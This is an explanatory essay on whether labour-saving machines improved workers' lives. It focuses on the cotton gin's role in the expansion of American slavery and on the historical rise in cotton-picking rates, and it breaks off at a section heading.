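# When new technology failed to improve workers' lives: the cotton gin, industrialisation and other cases

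## The claim that machines free workers, and how to test it

Machines let people produce more with less effort, and over two centuries they have contributed to very large rises in living standards. In several well-documented cases, though, workers' lives got worse while output rose. Planters in the American South greatly expanded slavery after the cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from the seed, came into use in the 1790s. British weavers who worked at home on handlooms lost most of their income in the early nineteenth century as factories adopted the power loom. Factory workers of the same period laboured long days in unhealthy towns, and colonial governments forced people to supply raw materials for the new industries.

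Historians and economists disagree about how much the machines were to blame for this and how long the losses lasted. Part of the disagreement is over facts, but a good deal of it comes from the claim that machines free workers, which people have made in several forms since antiquity.

### From Aristotle to Mill

In *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle divided a household's instruments into lifeless and living ones, and counted slaves among the living. He wrote that if shuttles could weave and plectrums could play the lyre by themselves, master craftsmen would not need servants and masters would not need slaves. He was explaining why households need slaves, and a page later he argued that some people are slaves by nature and that slavery is right for them. Later readers have often taken the passage as a prophecy of liberation, but Aristotle did not write that masters would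 free the slaves they no longer needed.

The Greek poet Antipater of Thessalonica was more cheerful. In *Epigram 9.418* of the Greek Anthology, a collection of short poems, he tells the women at the mill to stop grinding and sleep past cock-crow, because the goddess Demeter has given their work to the water nymphs, who leap onto the wheel and turn the stones. Wikipedia's *Antipater of Thessalonica* dates the watermill he describes to about 20 BC to AD 10. Whether such women slept late would have depended on who owned the mill and whether that person also owned the women. An owner who no longer needed them to grind grain could have sent them to work in the fields.

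By the nineteenth century the claim had become one about markets. On 16 December 1819 David Ricardo, the leading British economist of his day, told the House of Commons that machinery "did not lessen the demand for labour", according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. He was speaking about a plan by Robert Owen, a mill owner and reformer, to employ the poor on the land with spades instead of ploughs. Ricardo allowed that manufacturers might use machinery to make too much cotton or cloth, but he argued that once those goods were no longer profitable, the manufacturer would move his time and capital to something else.

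Two years later, when he withdrew part of this view, Ricardo explained the reasoning behind it. He had thought that labourers would gain as consumers, since the same money wages would buy more goods. He had also thought that wages would not fall, because the capitalist could still employ as much labour as before, though perhaps to make a different product. The argument depends on that second step, since a stocking-maker who cannot find work gains little from cheaper stockings.

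In *The Principles of Political Economy*, first published in 1848, the philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill wrote that it was questionable whether all the inventions yet made had "lightened the day's toil of any human being". He thought they had allowed a larger population to live the same life of drudgery, while manufacturers made fortunes and the middle classes gained in comfort. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* places the passage among the Malthusian ideas that dominated economics until late in the century, which held that population grows with production and absorbs the gain. But Mill expected inventions to improve everyone's lives if institutions were just and people deliberately limited population growth.

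Modern defenders of growth readily criticise the passage. The Breakthrough Institute's *Degrowth in the Age of Dickens* asks whether people who now doubt the value of more output would accept a return to British productivity of 170 years ago. That is a good reply to anyone who holds that machines never help, but a much weaker one to Mill, who wrote "hitherto" and "not yet" and was judging the record up to 1848. British families later had fewer children and working men got the vote, so the improvement that followed is at least compatible with the conditions he set.

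### Always, eventually, or under certain conditions

The strongest form of the claim is that higher productivity, or output per worker, always raises everyone's wages. The economists Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, call this belief the "productivity bandwagon". A single clear exception is enough to refute it, and they offer the handloom weavers, whose real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820 while their industry boomed.

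Most economists, if pressed, would claim only that workers gain in the long run. This is far harder to refute, mainly because the people who say it seldom say how long that is. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and his co-authors, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, accept that British labourers' wages did eventually reflect the productivity gains of the Industrial Revolution, but add that by many estimates this took longer than an average working lifetime. So the working class can gain in the long run even if most of the workers alive when the machines arrived never do. Anyone who wants to test the claim has to choose a number of years and decide whether a grandchild's wages make up for a grandparent's.

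Acemoglu and Johnson hold that technology helps workers under certain technical and political conditions. A machine may make a product so cheap that sales rise sharply and employers need more people for the steps that machines can't yet do. This happened in Britain when spinning machines produced large amounts of yarn that people still had to weave by hand. Or a technology may create new kinds of work that need people. Politically, workers must have enough power to claim a share of the gain. In Britain before 1832, fewer than one man in ten could vote, and the law kept workers from bargaining together.

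The conditional version of the claim fits more of the history than the others do, but a historian who looks for a missing condition after a bad outcome will usually find one. The claim is therefore useful only if its defenders name the conditions beforehand and then look at cases both with and without them.

### What "better off" can mean

Researchers measure workers' conditions in at least six ways.

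- The real wage, or consumption wage, is the wage divided by the price of what workers buy. The product wage divides it instead by the price of what the economy produces. The two part company when, say, cloth gets cheaper and bread does not.
- The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers.
- Hours means time at work over a day, a week or a year.
- Health covers length of life, illness and injury.
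- Control over one's work is a matter of who sets the pace and the method, and who decides when to stop.
- Legal freedom is the right to refuse a job, to leave it and to bargain jointly over it without punishment.

Wages and workers' share of output often move in opposite directions. Suppose output per worker doubles from 100 to 200 while the wage rises from 60 to 72. Workers earn a fifth more, but their share of output falls from 60 per cent to 36. Acemoglu and Johnson regard this as the usual pattern even when automation, in which machines take over tasks that people did before, goes well for workers. Wages may rise, but the owners of capital gain more. Someone concerned about poverty will therefore judge the same figures differently from someone concerned about inequality, and both judgements are reasonable.

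Shorter hours can likewise come with harder work. In *Capital Volume One*, Marx collected evidence on British textile mills before and after Parliament cut the working day to ten hours in 1847. Between 1839 and 1862, the spindles on one type of spinning machine, the mule, sped up from 5,000 to 6,000 turns a minute. In 1863 a member of Parliament, speaking for mill delegates, said that one person with two helpers used to mind two looms, but that one person now minded three without help. A factory inspector suspected that the strain contributed to deaths from lung disease. Marx was arguing a case, and the spindle figures begin eight years before the law, so the law cannot account for all of the increase. The size of the increase is still suggestive, because a machine that runs a fifth faster produces in ten hours what it used to produce in twelve.

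Pay can also rise while workers lose control over their work. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (Qin and Cheon, 2026) traces labour process theory, a line of research that treats the loss of control as a harm in its own right. Its central modern figure, Harry Braverman, argued that managers break a craft into small repetitive steps and keep the planning for themselves, so that the worker needs less skill and has less say. Critics have replied that Braverman romanticised craft work and made workers look more passive than they were. Even if they are right, losing control is still a separate harm from low pay. The historian David Landes, whom Acemoglu and Johnson cite, thought that some handloom weavers stayed poor at home because they would not trade their independence for better-paid factory discipline. Judged by wages alone, these weavers were worse off than factory workers, but they seem to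 have thought otherwise.

Most enslaved people received no wage, so historians cannot use wages, the usual measure, to judge how they lived. They have to look at food, housing, the pace of work, punishment and the break-up of families. More food would not make up for the absence of legal freedom.

### Why output per worker can rise while pay falls

The productivity bandwagon rests on confusing the average product, which is output per worker, with the marginal product, which is the extra output from one more worker. Employers look at the marginal product when deciding whether to hire and how much to offer.

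Take a weaving shop with ten interchangeable workers, before and after the owner installs a machine that does most of the weaving by itself.

| | Daily output with 9 workers | Daily output with 10 workers | Average product (10 workers) | Marginal product of the tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machine | 92 yards | 100 yards | 10 yards | 8 yards |
| After the machine | 147 yards | 150 yards | 15 yards | 3 yards |

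Output per worker has risen by half. But nine people can now mind nearly everything, and the tenth mostly carries and sweeps. If a yard brings in one shilling, the owner would have paid up to 8 shillings a day to keep a tenth worker before, but will now pay no more than 3. Since any of the ten could do the sweeping, none of them can hold out for more. Their combined daily pay therefore falls from 80 shillings out of 100 in revenue to 30 out of 150.

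Economists long presumed that the two products move together, and Acemoglu and Johnson explain when they do. In the textbook Cobb-Douglas formula for production, the marginal product is a fixed fraction of the average product:

marginal product = (1 − α) × average product

Here α is the weight of machines and other capital in production. As long as α stays constant, anything that raises workers' average productivity raises their marginal productivity in proportion. Automation can be modelled as a rise in α, because machines do more of the work. In the weaving shop, 1 − α drops from 0.8 to 0.2, so marginal productivity falls from 8 (0.8 × 10) to 3 (0.2 × 15) even though average productivity rises from 10 to 15.

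Wages can recover if the owner can keep buying machines at the same price and selling the cloth. He will soon have more machines than ten people can mind, and the tenth worker will become valuable again. More generally, according to Acemoglu and Johnson, wages follow productivity if doubling all inputs doubles output and if the price of capital does not rise as firms demand more of it. Whether this happens, and how quickly, is an empirical question.

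### Outside options and force

How the weavers in the example fare also depends on their outside option, meaning what they could get by leaving their present employer or owner. If they could earn 6 shillings a day elsewhere, none would stay for 3. The owner would lay people off until the last one he kept added at least 6 shillings' worth of cloth, and the others would take the jobs paying 6 shillings. They would lose something, but not very much. If there were no other work, all ten would stay and accept 3, so the same machine would do them far more harm.

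Coerced labour is work obtained by force or the threat of force. The term covers slavery, serfdom, work compelled by the state, and debt peonage, in which an employer keeps workers from leaving through debts they cannot pay off. The legal definition is a little narrower. The International Labour Organization's Forced Labour Convention of 1930 defines forced labour as work "exacted from any person under the menace of any penalty" that the person has not volunteered to do. The European Labour Authority defines volunteering as free and informed consent together with the freedom to leave at any time. The convention exempts military service and some prison labour, among other things, and it let governments keep using forced labour for public purposes during a transitional period.

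A poor outside option is not coercion by this definition. Whether workers are coerced affects who gains from a new machine. When a technology raises the marginal product of free workers, employers compete for them and pay tends to rise. If the workers are enslaved, their purchase price rises instead, and the gain goes to the owner. So even if Ricardo was right that machinery does not lessen the demand for labour, that demand would not have helped people who were being bought and sold.

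### Why before and after is not enough

If conditions get worse after a machine arrives, that alone does not show that the machine was the cause. Calling it the cause implies that things would have gone better without it, which is a claim about a counterfactual, a course of events that never took place. According to *Koyama on Counterfactual History* (2017), the economic historian Mark Koyama takes this point from the philosopher David Hume and adds that historians who dislike counterfactuals use them implicitly whenever they write that one thing caused another.

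The Commons debate of 1819 illustrates how hard it is to separate the effects of machines from other causes. Everyone agreed that the country was in distress. Ricardo blamed the laws that kept grain expensive, barriers against foreign goods and the national debt, which he said drove capital abroad. Another member, Alderman Waithman, blamed excessive taxation. Britain had also just come out of two decades of war, and its population was growing fast. Power looms were spreading in the same years, so a simple comparison of 1800 with 1820 would attribute the effects of all these causes to the looms. The comparison can also hide a benefit of machines. If wages stayed flat while the population grew quickly, machines may have kept them from falling.

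Economists try to get round this with natural experiments, events that affected some people or places and spared others for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Cantoni and Yuchtman (2020) survey the method in *Historical Natural Experiments*. One of their examples is Melissa Dell's study of the mita, a system of forced mine labour in colonial Peru. Dell used the system's sharp geographical boundary to trace its effect on economic development today. Cantoni and Yuchtman point out that other colonial institutions may have mattered just as much but lacked such sharp boundaries, so the method favours questions for which a clear comparison happens to exist.

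A machine's effects usually spread beyond the places that use it. A handloom weaver in a district without power looms still sold cloth in the same market as the factories, at the price the factories had driven down. Comparing that district with one full of power looms might therefore show little difference, and a careless reader would conclude that the looms had done no harm.

The result also depends on the counterfactual. We can compare what happened with what would have happened without the machine, or with the same machine under different laws. For Antipater's millers, the second counterfactual would be a water wheel and the right to leave the mill. A machine may have made workers' lives worse where it was used, even though it would have improved them under other laws. In that case, both the machine and the law caused the harm.

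## The cotton gin and the growth of American slavery

The cotton gin is the standard example of a machine that saved labour but enlarged slavery. Historians can trace its effects unusually closely because merchants recorded the cotton, the census counted the population, and slaveholders wrote down the prices of the people they bought and sold. These records support much of the familiar story but contradict parts of it, including its account of how people cleaned cotton before the gin.

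### How people cleaned cotton before and after 1793

Cotton fibre, or lint, grows around seeds that have to be removed before spinning. Sea Island cotton, which grew on the coast of Georgia and South Carolina, had long fibres and smooth seeds. Upland cotton, which could grow inland, had shorter fibres, and its most common colonial variety had "fuzzy" seeds that the lint clung to (Olmstead and Rhode, 2008, *Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy*).

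People had machines for separating cotton fibre from seed long before Eli Whitney. The fullest collection of evidence on them is *Effect of Eli Whitney’s cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning*, a case study by AI Impacts, a research group that looks for sudden jumps in the history of technology. It relies heavily on *Inventing the Cotton Gin* (2003) by the historian Angela Lakwete, who traces the single-roller gin to a fifth-century Buddhist painting. A roller gin pinches the fibre and pulls it off the seed, which keeps the fibre whole. Workers turned early versions with one hand. The foot gin left both hands free to feed in the cotton. The barrel gin ran on animal or water power but still needed people to feed it. It hardly raised output per worker, and it injured people because nobody could stop it quickly.

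In 1788 Joseph Eve introduced a self-feeding roller gin. Lakwete writes that skilled foot ginners were "the most valuable men a planter owned or hired", and that a planter with Eve's gin could send them to grow cotton and leave the cleaning to ordinary workers. But the machine was expensive and unreliable, and it shook so much that it needed a reinforced building. Most planters kept their foot gins. Lakwete found that planters used the foot gin, which was also a roller gin, for upland cotton too, although many accounts hold that roller gins could not clean upland cotton at all.

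Whitney's gin, which he patented in 1794, replaced the rollers with a wooden cylinder studded with coarse wire teeth. As the cylinder turned, the teeth pulled the lint through gaps in a metal grate that were too narrow for the seeds. A brush then removed the lint from the teeth. At first the operator had to keep opening the machine to clear it by hand, according to The TRIZ Journal, a periodical about methods of invention. The teeth also tore the fibre, and textile makers complained.

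In 1796 Hodgen Holmes, a blacksmith and mechanic on a South Carolina plantation, patented a version of the cotton gin with fine-toothed circular saws on a single shaft. It treated the fibre more gently, and Lienhard, an engineer at the University of Houston, notes that this method eventually prevailed. According to Reid (2021), in *Hidden Histories of the Cotton Gin*, Holmes first applied to protect the invention in 1787. If that date is right, the saw gin is older than Whitney's machine.

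Popular accounts usually compare Whitney's gin with cleaning by hand. *The Disaster of Innovation*, an article for history teachers, says that a worker needed hours to clean one pound by hand and that the gin cleaned more than 50 pounds a day. But Whitney estimated that a foot ginner averaged 25 pounds a day, half of 50 pounds. He also claimed that two people using his gin could replace a hundred foot ginners, which comes to 1,250 pounds a day each. AI Impacts thinks he was exaggerating, because estimates for the improved gins of the next few years stay below 400 pounds a day per person. Even so, 400 pounds would be sixteen times a foot ginner's output.

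Planters wanted the new gin. In 1795 a Mississippi planter, Daniel Clark, built one in breach of Whitney's patent after seeing a traveller's drawings. Five years later almost every plantation there had one.

### Why saving labour raised the demand for labour

The slowest step in production, or bottleneck, limits total output. If a planter's workers could clean only 5,000 pounds of cotton in a season, he gained nothing by growing 10,000. A faster gin removed that limit, and output then depended on how much cotton people could grow and pick. Inventors tried to build a mechanical cotton picker before the Civil War, but all of them failed, so a planter who wanted to sell more cotton needed more people in the fields.

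Whether total work rises or falls depends on how much the cotton crop expands. In an invented example, 100 pounds of lint takes 20 days to grow and pick and 20 days to clean, or 40 days in all. A new gin cuts the cleaning to 2 days, so the same 100 pounds takes 22 days.

| Crop and gin | Days growing and picking | Days cleaning | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 lb, old gin | 200 | 200 | 400 |
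| 1,000 lb, new gin | 200 | 20 | 220 |
| 2,000 lb, new gin | 400 | 40 | 440 |

The machine saves the planter 180 days of work if he keeps to 1,000 pounds, but if he doubles the crop, he needs more labour than he did before he had it. Total labour exceeds its earlier level once output is more than about 1.82 times what it was (40 divided by 22). Field labour rises with the first extra pound, because the gin doesn't speed up field work.

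These figures assume that the old way of cleaning was very slow. A foot ginner who cleaned 25 pounds a day would need 4 days for 100 pounds, so the new gin would cut the total only from 24 days to 22. Total labour would then rise if the crop grew by more than about 9 per cent. But a smaller saving would also give the planter less reason to expand.

A planter expands if another field hand brings in more than the hand costs. Suppose 100 pounds of lint sells for $20 and a day of labour costs 50 cents. With the old gin in the example, cleaning costs $10, so the 20 days of field work bring in the other $10, or 50 cents a day. With the new gin, cleaning costs $1 and the same field work brings in $19, or 95 cents a day. The marginal product of a field hand, measured in money, has nearly doubled, although nobody in the field works faster. The price of cotton actually fell as the crop grew, which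 passed part of the gain to mill owners and people who bought cloth, but British mills kept buying more, so the price did not fall far enough to stop the expansion.

Free field hands could have bargained their wages up towards 95 cents. Because the law let planters buy people instead, the gain raised the price of enslaved people, which the buyer paid to the previous owner. The buyer did not have to provide better food, clothing or shelter when cotton became more profitable, and he also owned any children born to the women he enslaved.

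### The crop, the population and the forced move west

Levi Woodbury, Secretary of the Treasury, estimated the American cotton crop for Congress in 1836 in *Tables and Notes on the Cultivation, Manufacture, and Foreign Trade of Cotton*. He put it at 2 million pounds in 1791, 5 million in 1793, 35 million in 1800 and 180 million in 1821, a ninetyfold increase in thirty years. Daniel Webster told the Senate in 1850, in *Speech of Hon. Daniel Webster*, that cotton exports in 1790 and 1791 had been worth at most forty or fifty thousand dollars a year. He thought that John Jay, who negotiated a treaty with Britain in 1794, had not known that the United States exported any cotton.

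The table below shows the cotton crop, the number of enslaved people in each census, and the price of a healthy young man in the New Orleans slave market. The prices are from a series by the economic historian Stanley Engerman, which Sutch reproduces in *Slave prices, value of the slave stock, and annual estimates*.

| Year | Enslaved people | Cotton crop (million lb) | Price of a prime field hand |
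|---|---|---|---|
| 1790 | 697,681 | 1.5 | – |
| 1800 | 893,602 | 35 | – |
| 1810 | 1,191,362 | 85 | $624 |
| 1820 | 1,538,022 | 160 | $875 |
| 1830 | 2,009,043 | 350 | $591 |
| 1840 | 2,487,355 | – | $773 |
| 1850 | 3,204,313 | – | $756 |
| 1860 | 3,953,760 | – | $1,513 |

The growth of the enslaved population from 700,000 people to more than three million is weak evidence of the gin's effect, though popular accounts often rely on it. *The Disaster of Innovation* calls this growth "striking evidence" of the South's growing dependence on slavery. Congress banned the import of enslaved Africans from 1808, and after that almost all the growth came from births, as Engerman, Sutch and Wright explain in *Slavery*. The enslaved population would probably have grown this way without cotton, as long as owners did not free people in large numbers. The free population grew even faster, so the enslaved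 share of all Americans fell from 18 per cent in 1790 to 13 per cent in 1860.

Prices are better evidence. The price of a prime field hand more than doubled between 1805 and 1860, even though the number of enslaved people nearly quadrupled, which by itself should have lowered prices. After adjusting for changes in the general price level, Olmstead and Rhode put the rise at 1.9 per cent a year from 1804 to 1860. Buyers must have expected a field hand to earn them much more than before. The gin was only one reason, along with British demand, fertile western land and faster picking. Sutch's table starts in 1800, so it can't be used to compare prices just before and just after Whitney's gin.

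The timing and location of slavery's growth also fit the view that cotton drove it. Engerman and colleagues connect the last wave of imports from Africa, between 1793 and 1807, with the rise of cotton as an export. *Total Slave Population by State, 1790-1860* shows that the number of enslaved people rose from 29,264 in 1790 to 462,198 in 1860 in Georgia, and from 47,449 in 1820 to 435,080 in 1860 in Alabama. In Mississippi it rose from 17,088 in 1810 to 436,631 in 1860. In Virginia, an old tobacco state, it rose only from 392,516 to 490,865 over the same fifty years.

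Virginia's enslaved population grew slowly because owners and traders were taking people away. Estimates of how many people they moved from the older states to the cotton states between 1790 and 1860 range from about 835,000 to more than a million. The higher figure is about twice the number of Africans the Atlantic trade had brought to mainland North America. Lumen Learning's *The Decline of Northern Slavery and the Rise of the Cotton Kingdom* values the domestic slave trade at more than $12 million a year and lists bankers, doctors, lawyers, insurance brokers and shipping agents among those who profited.

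It is less clear how many of these people were sold through the market. Engerman and colleagues report recent estimates that about half moved with their owners and traders sold the other half. LibreTexts' *The Domestic Slave Trade* says that slaveholders in Virginia alone sold more than half a million people between 1790 and 1859, and that at least 185,000 were sold from Maryland and 71,000 from Kentucky. These figures total more than 750,000, well above the 500,000 that would be half of the million people moved. They may include sales between neighbours and to other old states.

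Owners had a strong financial reason to send enslaved people west. Olmstead and Rhode (2010), in *Productivity Growth and the Regional Dynamics of Antebellum Southern Development*, calculate that each enslaved farm worker in the newer states produced 89 per cent more cotton than one in the old states in 1810, and 109 per cent more by 1860. A free family thinking of moving would have weighed the extra income against the pain of leaving relatives behind. Olmstead and Rhode point out that such ties counted for much less when an owner made the decision, because he received the income while the people he moved lost their relatives.

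*The Disaster of Innovation* acknowledges that the gin may have made the working day easier for a few enslaved people, since picking out seeds by hand was painful. Most worked in the cotton fields from sunrise to sunset during the harvest season, and into the night when the moon was full, under threat of being whipped or sold away from their families.

### How much changed in 1793

AI Impacts estimated that Whitney's gin advanced cotton cleaning by the equivalent of 10 to 25 years of progress at the earlier rate. It collected claims about how many pounds one person could clean in a day and fitted a trend to the credible ones. On its rough estimate, output per person had been growing by about 4 per cent a year before Whitney, so his gin would have cleaned between 1.5 and 2.7 times as much per worker as the best earlier machine. Most of the claims are second-hand or third-hand, and AI Impacts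 does not consider them very reliable.

The best machine before Whitney's, however, was Eve's gin, which few planters owned. Most used foot gins, and for them the improvement was larger. The estimate is therefore a better guide to Whitney's inventiveness than to his effect on a typical plantation. Still, some growers had little use for his gin, since foot gins remained in use until the 1860s.

AI Impacts' second finding is that cotton output was already rising fast before 1793 and kept rising along much the same path afterwards. This is harder to reconcile with the usual story than the first finding. In Woodbury's figures, output grew by half from 1791 to 1792, by two-thirds the next year, and then by about a third a year until 1800. Whitney applied for his patent only at the end of October 1793, so he can have had very little effect on that year's crop.

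But the evidence for this early growth is weak. AI Impacts took its output figures from a series that it traces to the agricultural historian Lewis Gray, part of which appears in Macmillan's *Growth of Cotton Production in the United States, 1790–1830*. Multiplying any of Macmillan's figures by 478.5 pounds, the weight of a large bale, gives Woodbury's estimate for the same year. Gray's series is therefore almost certainly Woodbury's in different units, not independent support for it. Woodbury was writing more than forty years later, and he mostly rounded to the nearest million pounds when the whole crop was two or three million. AI Impacts also found export figures from before 1790 that roughly fit the trend, although it had to set aside an unusually low one for 1790.

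The Department of Agriculture's *Production and Price of Cotton for One Hundred Years* (1895), by Watkins, drew the opposite conclusion from much the same numbers, including Woodbury's estimates. Watkins included the years before 1795 "merely to show" how quickly the gin raised production.

A crop can grow very fast from almost nothing without any new machine, so a better test is how large it could have become with the old ones. If a foot ginner cleaned 25 pounds a day for 300 days a year, the crop of 1793 needed fewer than 700 ginners and the crop of 1821 would have needed 24,000. That is a large number of skilled workers, but the country had almost 1.6 million enslaved people by then. Cleaning the 1821 crop by hand, at a pound a day, would have taken 600,000 people. Large-scale cotton growing would therefore have been possible with foot gins, though considerably more expensive. The familiar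 belief that it was impossible before Whitney depends on comparing his gin with cleaning by hand.

This is close to Lakwete's position. She argues that the history of cotton and the gin in America was one of continuity, since planters used roller gins well before 1794 and the makers of roller and saw gins competed for decades afterwards. In her account, the idea of 1794 as a turning point came from Phineas Miller, Whitney's business partner, who had a patent to defend, and from a judge named Johnson. Olmstead and Rhode think she makes a strong case that cleaning cotton was less of a bottleneck than most historians suppose.

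Lakwete's argument considerably weakens Whitney's reputation as the man who made the Cotton South. It does less to weaken the economic explanation, which requires only that cleaning cotton became cheaper and that planters responded by growing more. Whitney himself may not have mattered much. Holmes was at most two years behind him and possibly ahead, so planters would probably have had a saw gin before 1800 without Whitney.

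### Whether cotton needed slavery

Gavin Wright, a Stanford economic historian and one of Engerman's co-authors, accepts that cotton expanded slavery but denies that it had to. In *Tawney Lecture 2019* (Wright 2020), he argues that industry needed cheap cotton but "cheap cotton did not need slavery". Sugar required expensive equipment and large estates, whereas a family could grow cotton efficiently on a small farm, in places where free farmers would have been willing to settle. Wright calls slavery a "pre-existing condition" of the South. The first mainland planters to grow cotton used enslaved workers because they already owned them and wanted a more profitable crop than tobacco or indigo.

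*Slavery and Economic Growth in the Early United States*, in Behavioral Scientist, considers what might have happened if the new Constitution had abolished slavery in 1790. Abolition was unlikely then, according to the article, but it might have allowed family farms to spread across the cotton region as they did across Ohio and Illinois. Wright (2022), in *Slavery and the Rise of the Nineteenth-Century American Economy*, goes further and doubts that slavery produced more cotton than free farmers would have. Slaveholders neglected roads and railways, attracted few immigrants and had enslaved workers grow much of the plantation's own food.

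Evidence from the beginning and end of the period partly supports him. Olmstead and Rhode cite an earlier historian's claim that in the 1790s cotton in the Southeast was at first a small farmer's crop, which larger slaveholders took up only gradually. After emancipation, the biggest source of additional cotton was white farmers in the Piedmont, the hill country between the coastal plain and the mountains. By the 1880s the price in Liverpool had returned to its pre-Civil War level. The crop thus recovered without slavery, although the recovery took well over a decade and relied on railways that had not existed in 1790.

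The years in between are harder for Wright to explain. By the 1850s farms without enslaved workers grew only 5 to 10 per cent of the crop, less than one might expect if cotton suited family farms so well. One possible reason is that large plantations were more efficient. The economists Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman calculated that enslaved people in gangs on the larger plantations produced over 70 per cent more than free farmers. Wright replied that their data came from 1859, an unusually good year for cotton.

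Another possible reason is that slaveholders got the best land. They could borrow against the people they owned and use the money to buy large tracts of the most fertile soil in the West. In that case, their advantage was access to credit, and the small share of free farmers is weak evidence of how well free farmers could grow cotton.

Francis, an economic historian from Wales, objects to the settlement part of the argument, maintaining that enslaved people supplied labour in places where free settlers preferred not to go. This is a serious difficulty because Wright's imagined South would have had to persuade people to move to places where slaveholders could simply send them. Free farmers might have settled the hills of Georgia readily but the hot river bottoms of Mississippi much more slowly. Cotton production would then have grown, but probably more slowly and in different places.

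If Wright is correct, the gin could have raised the incomes of free farmers under different laws. But planters in 1793 owned enslaved people and could buy more, and the gin made buying them more profitable by lowering the cost of cleaning cotton.

### Whether slavery was dying out

Many accounts go further and claim that slavery was dying out until the gin revived it. Lumen Learning says that slavery's profitability had lagged in tobacco and that cotton "gave it new life". *Slavery in the Antebellum South* reports that many Americans in the early nineteenth century believed slavery would soon die out on its own. But by 1800 the cotton crop was already seven times what it had been in 1793, so they were badly wrong about their own time, and they may have been wrong about the 1780s as well.

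Slavery showed signs of decline after the Revolution. Vermont banned it in 1777, and by 1804 every northern state had ended it or passed a law to end it gradually. In 1787 Congress banned it in the territory north of the Ohio River. In Virginia the number of free black people rose from 12,866 in 1790 to 30,570 in 1810, and in Maryland nearly a quarter of the black population was free by 1810.

Even in Virginia, those 30,570 people were only about 7 per cent of the black population. The signs are harder to find farther south, where slavery had grown in South Carolina and Georgia without upland cotton. Rice planters had made South Carolina two-thirds black by 1730. Georgia allowed slavery only from 1750, and within twenty years more than 40 per cent of its people were black, nearly all of them presumably enslaved.

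Delaware gives some idea of how slavery might have faded without cotton. Its enslaved population fell at almost every census, from 8,887 in 1790 to 1,798 in 1860, but slavery had still not ended there after seventy years. Owners could also put enslaved people to other work. In Richmond, iron and tobacco factories used so much slave labour that the city's enslaved population was still growing in the 1850s.

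Slavery was probably weakening in the Upper South, rather than about to disappear from the whole South. Cotton then gave slaveholders in Virginia and Maryland a reason not to free people, because planters farther south would pay well for them. The share of black Americans who were free fell from 13.2 per cent in 1820 to 11 per cent in 1860. Another cause of this fall was that nearly every southern state made it harder for owners to free anyone after Nat Turner led a slave rebellion in Virginia in 1831.

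Cotton also made it far more expensive to abolish slavery by compensating slaveholders, as Britain did in its colonies in the 1830s. Sutch estimates that the market value of enslaved people in the United States rose from $291 million in 1805 to more than $3 billion in 1860. On the eve of the Civil War, their market value made up 44 per cent of all wealth in the cotton states.

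## Why cotton picking sped up fourfold under slavery

Buyers paid more for enslaved people partly because each was picking more cotton. Once planters had a fast gin, picking became the slowest step. In the early 1820s, workers could pick only half to three-quarters of the acreage they could plant, according to a historian of South Carolina whom Olmstead and Rhode cite. By the Civil War, an enslaved person picked about four times as much cotton in a day as in 1801, still by hand. Scholars have argued bitterly over the reason since 2014, when the historian Edward Baptist attributed the increase mainly to torture.

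### What the picking books recorded

The evidence comes from books in which slaveholders wrote down how much each person picked. At the end of the day people carried their baskets to the gin house, where a driver hung each one on a scale and the overseer chalked the weight on a slate beside the picker's name. By the 1810s, planters could buy account books with ready-made columns for these weights. The most popular, which Thomas Affleck first published in 1847, eventually came in versions for up to 40, 80 and 120 hands, with pages for births, deaths and each person's market value. Two pages from the Eustatia plantation in Mississippi, for one week of October 1860, list about 260 weights for 54 people.

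Absentee owners used the books to check on their overseers. In 1834 President Andrew Jackson, whose crop had come in far smaller than he expected, told his son to keep a "cotton Book" and hold the overseer responsible for its accuracy. Slaveholders also compared the weight of cotton each person picked with their earlier totals to decide whom to whip. J. W. Monett of Mississippi described in the 1830s how the overseer went down the slate after the weighing and called out everyone who had brought in less than usual. Those whose reasons he rejected had to lie face down for ten, twenty or fifty lashes.

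Olmstead and Rhode collected 704,800 daily picking weights from 142 plantations, covering 509 harvests and about 6,200 people. On their fitted trend, the average daily weight for upland cotton rose from 28.1 pounds in 1801 to 114.2 pounds in 1862. These weights include the seeds, and three or four pounds of seed cotton made one pound of lint. The weight roughly quadrupled, which is an increase of about 300 per cent, though Baptist and others call it 400 per cent.

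Women did as much of the picking as men, and children picked too. *Slave Productivity in Cotton Picking*, a later draft by Olmstead and Rhode (2020), found that women picked about 2 per cent more a day than men before 1840 and 7 to 11 per cent less afterwards.

The trend before 1820 is based on only 31 of the harvests. Some of the rise also came from the move west. The table gives the average pounds picked per person per day in the older seaboard states and the newer states farther west.

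| Year | Older states | Newer states |
|---|---|---|
| 1811 | 38.7 | 42.3 |
| 1840 | 61.3 | 110.7 |
| 1862 | 84.4 | 125.4 |

But picking sped up in both regions, and better land cannot explain the rise within individual plantations. When Olmstead and Rhode compared each plantation only with itself in other years, the rate still rose by 1.87 per cent a year, enough to triple it over the whole period.

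### A plant that was easier to pick

Olmstead and Rhode attribute most of the rise to new kinds of cotton. In 1806 a traveller, Walter Burling, brought seed from Mexico City to Natchez, Mississippi, and planters crossed the Mexican plants with their own. The new cotton had large bolls, or pods, which opened so wide that the fibre hung out, and more of them ripened at once. This let a picker gather more with each movement of the hand. By the late 1820s a Mississippi planter, Rush Nutt, had bred an improved hybrid called Petit Gulf, and dozens of others followed. Ordinary seed sold for about 25 cents a bushel, but a variety called Banana at first sold for a hundred dollars.

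Comparisons on a single plantation are better evidence of what new seed achieved than its high price. The price shows that planters expected a lot, but they dismissed some varieties as humbugs after trying them. In 1823 James Tait of Alabama grew the old cotton alongside the new Mexican kind, and set daily tasks averaging 25 per cent more for the Mexican. In 1847 people on the Stirling plantation in Louisiana spent four days picking a newer variety, Mastodon. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that they picked 32 per cent more on those days than on others, after adjusting for the date and for differences between pickers.

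Multiplied together, these two gains make picking about 1.65 times as fast, well short of four. But planters changed varieties more than twice, and the longer record from Louisiana's Oakland plantation suggests a larger effect. People there averaged 71 pounds a day in the 1810s, when the owner planted an old variety, and 147 pounds on ten days in 1839 and 1840. However, much besides the seed could have changed in those twenty-odd years, including how hard the owners drove people.

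### Quotas and the whip

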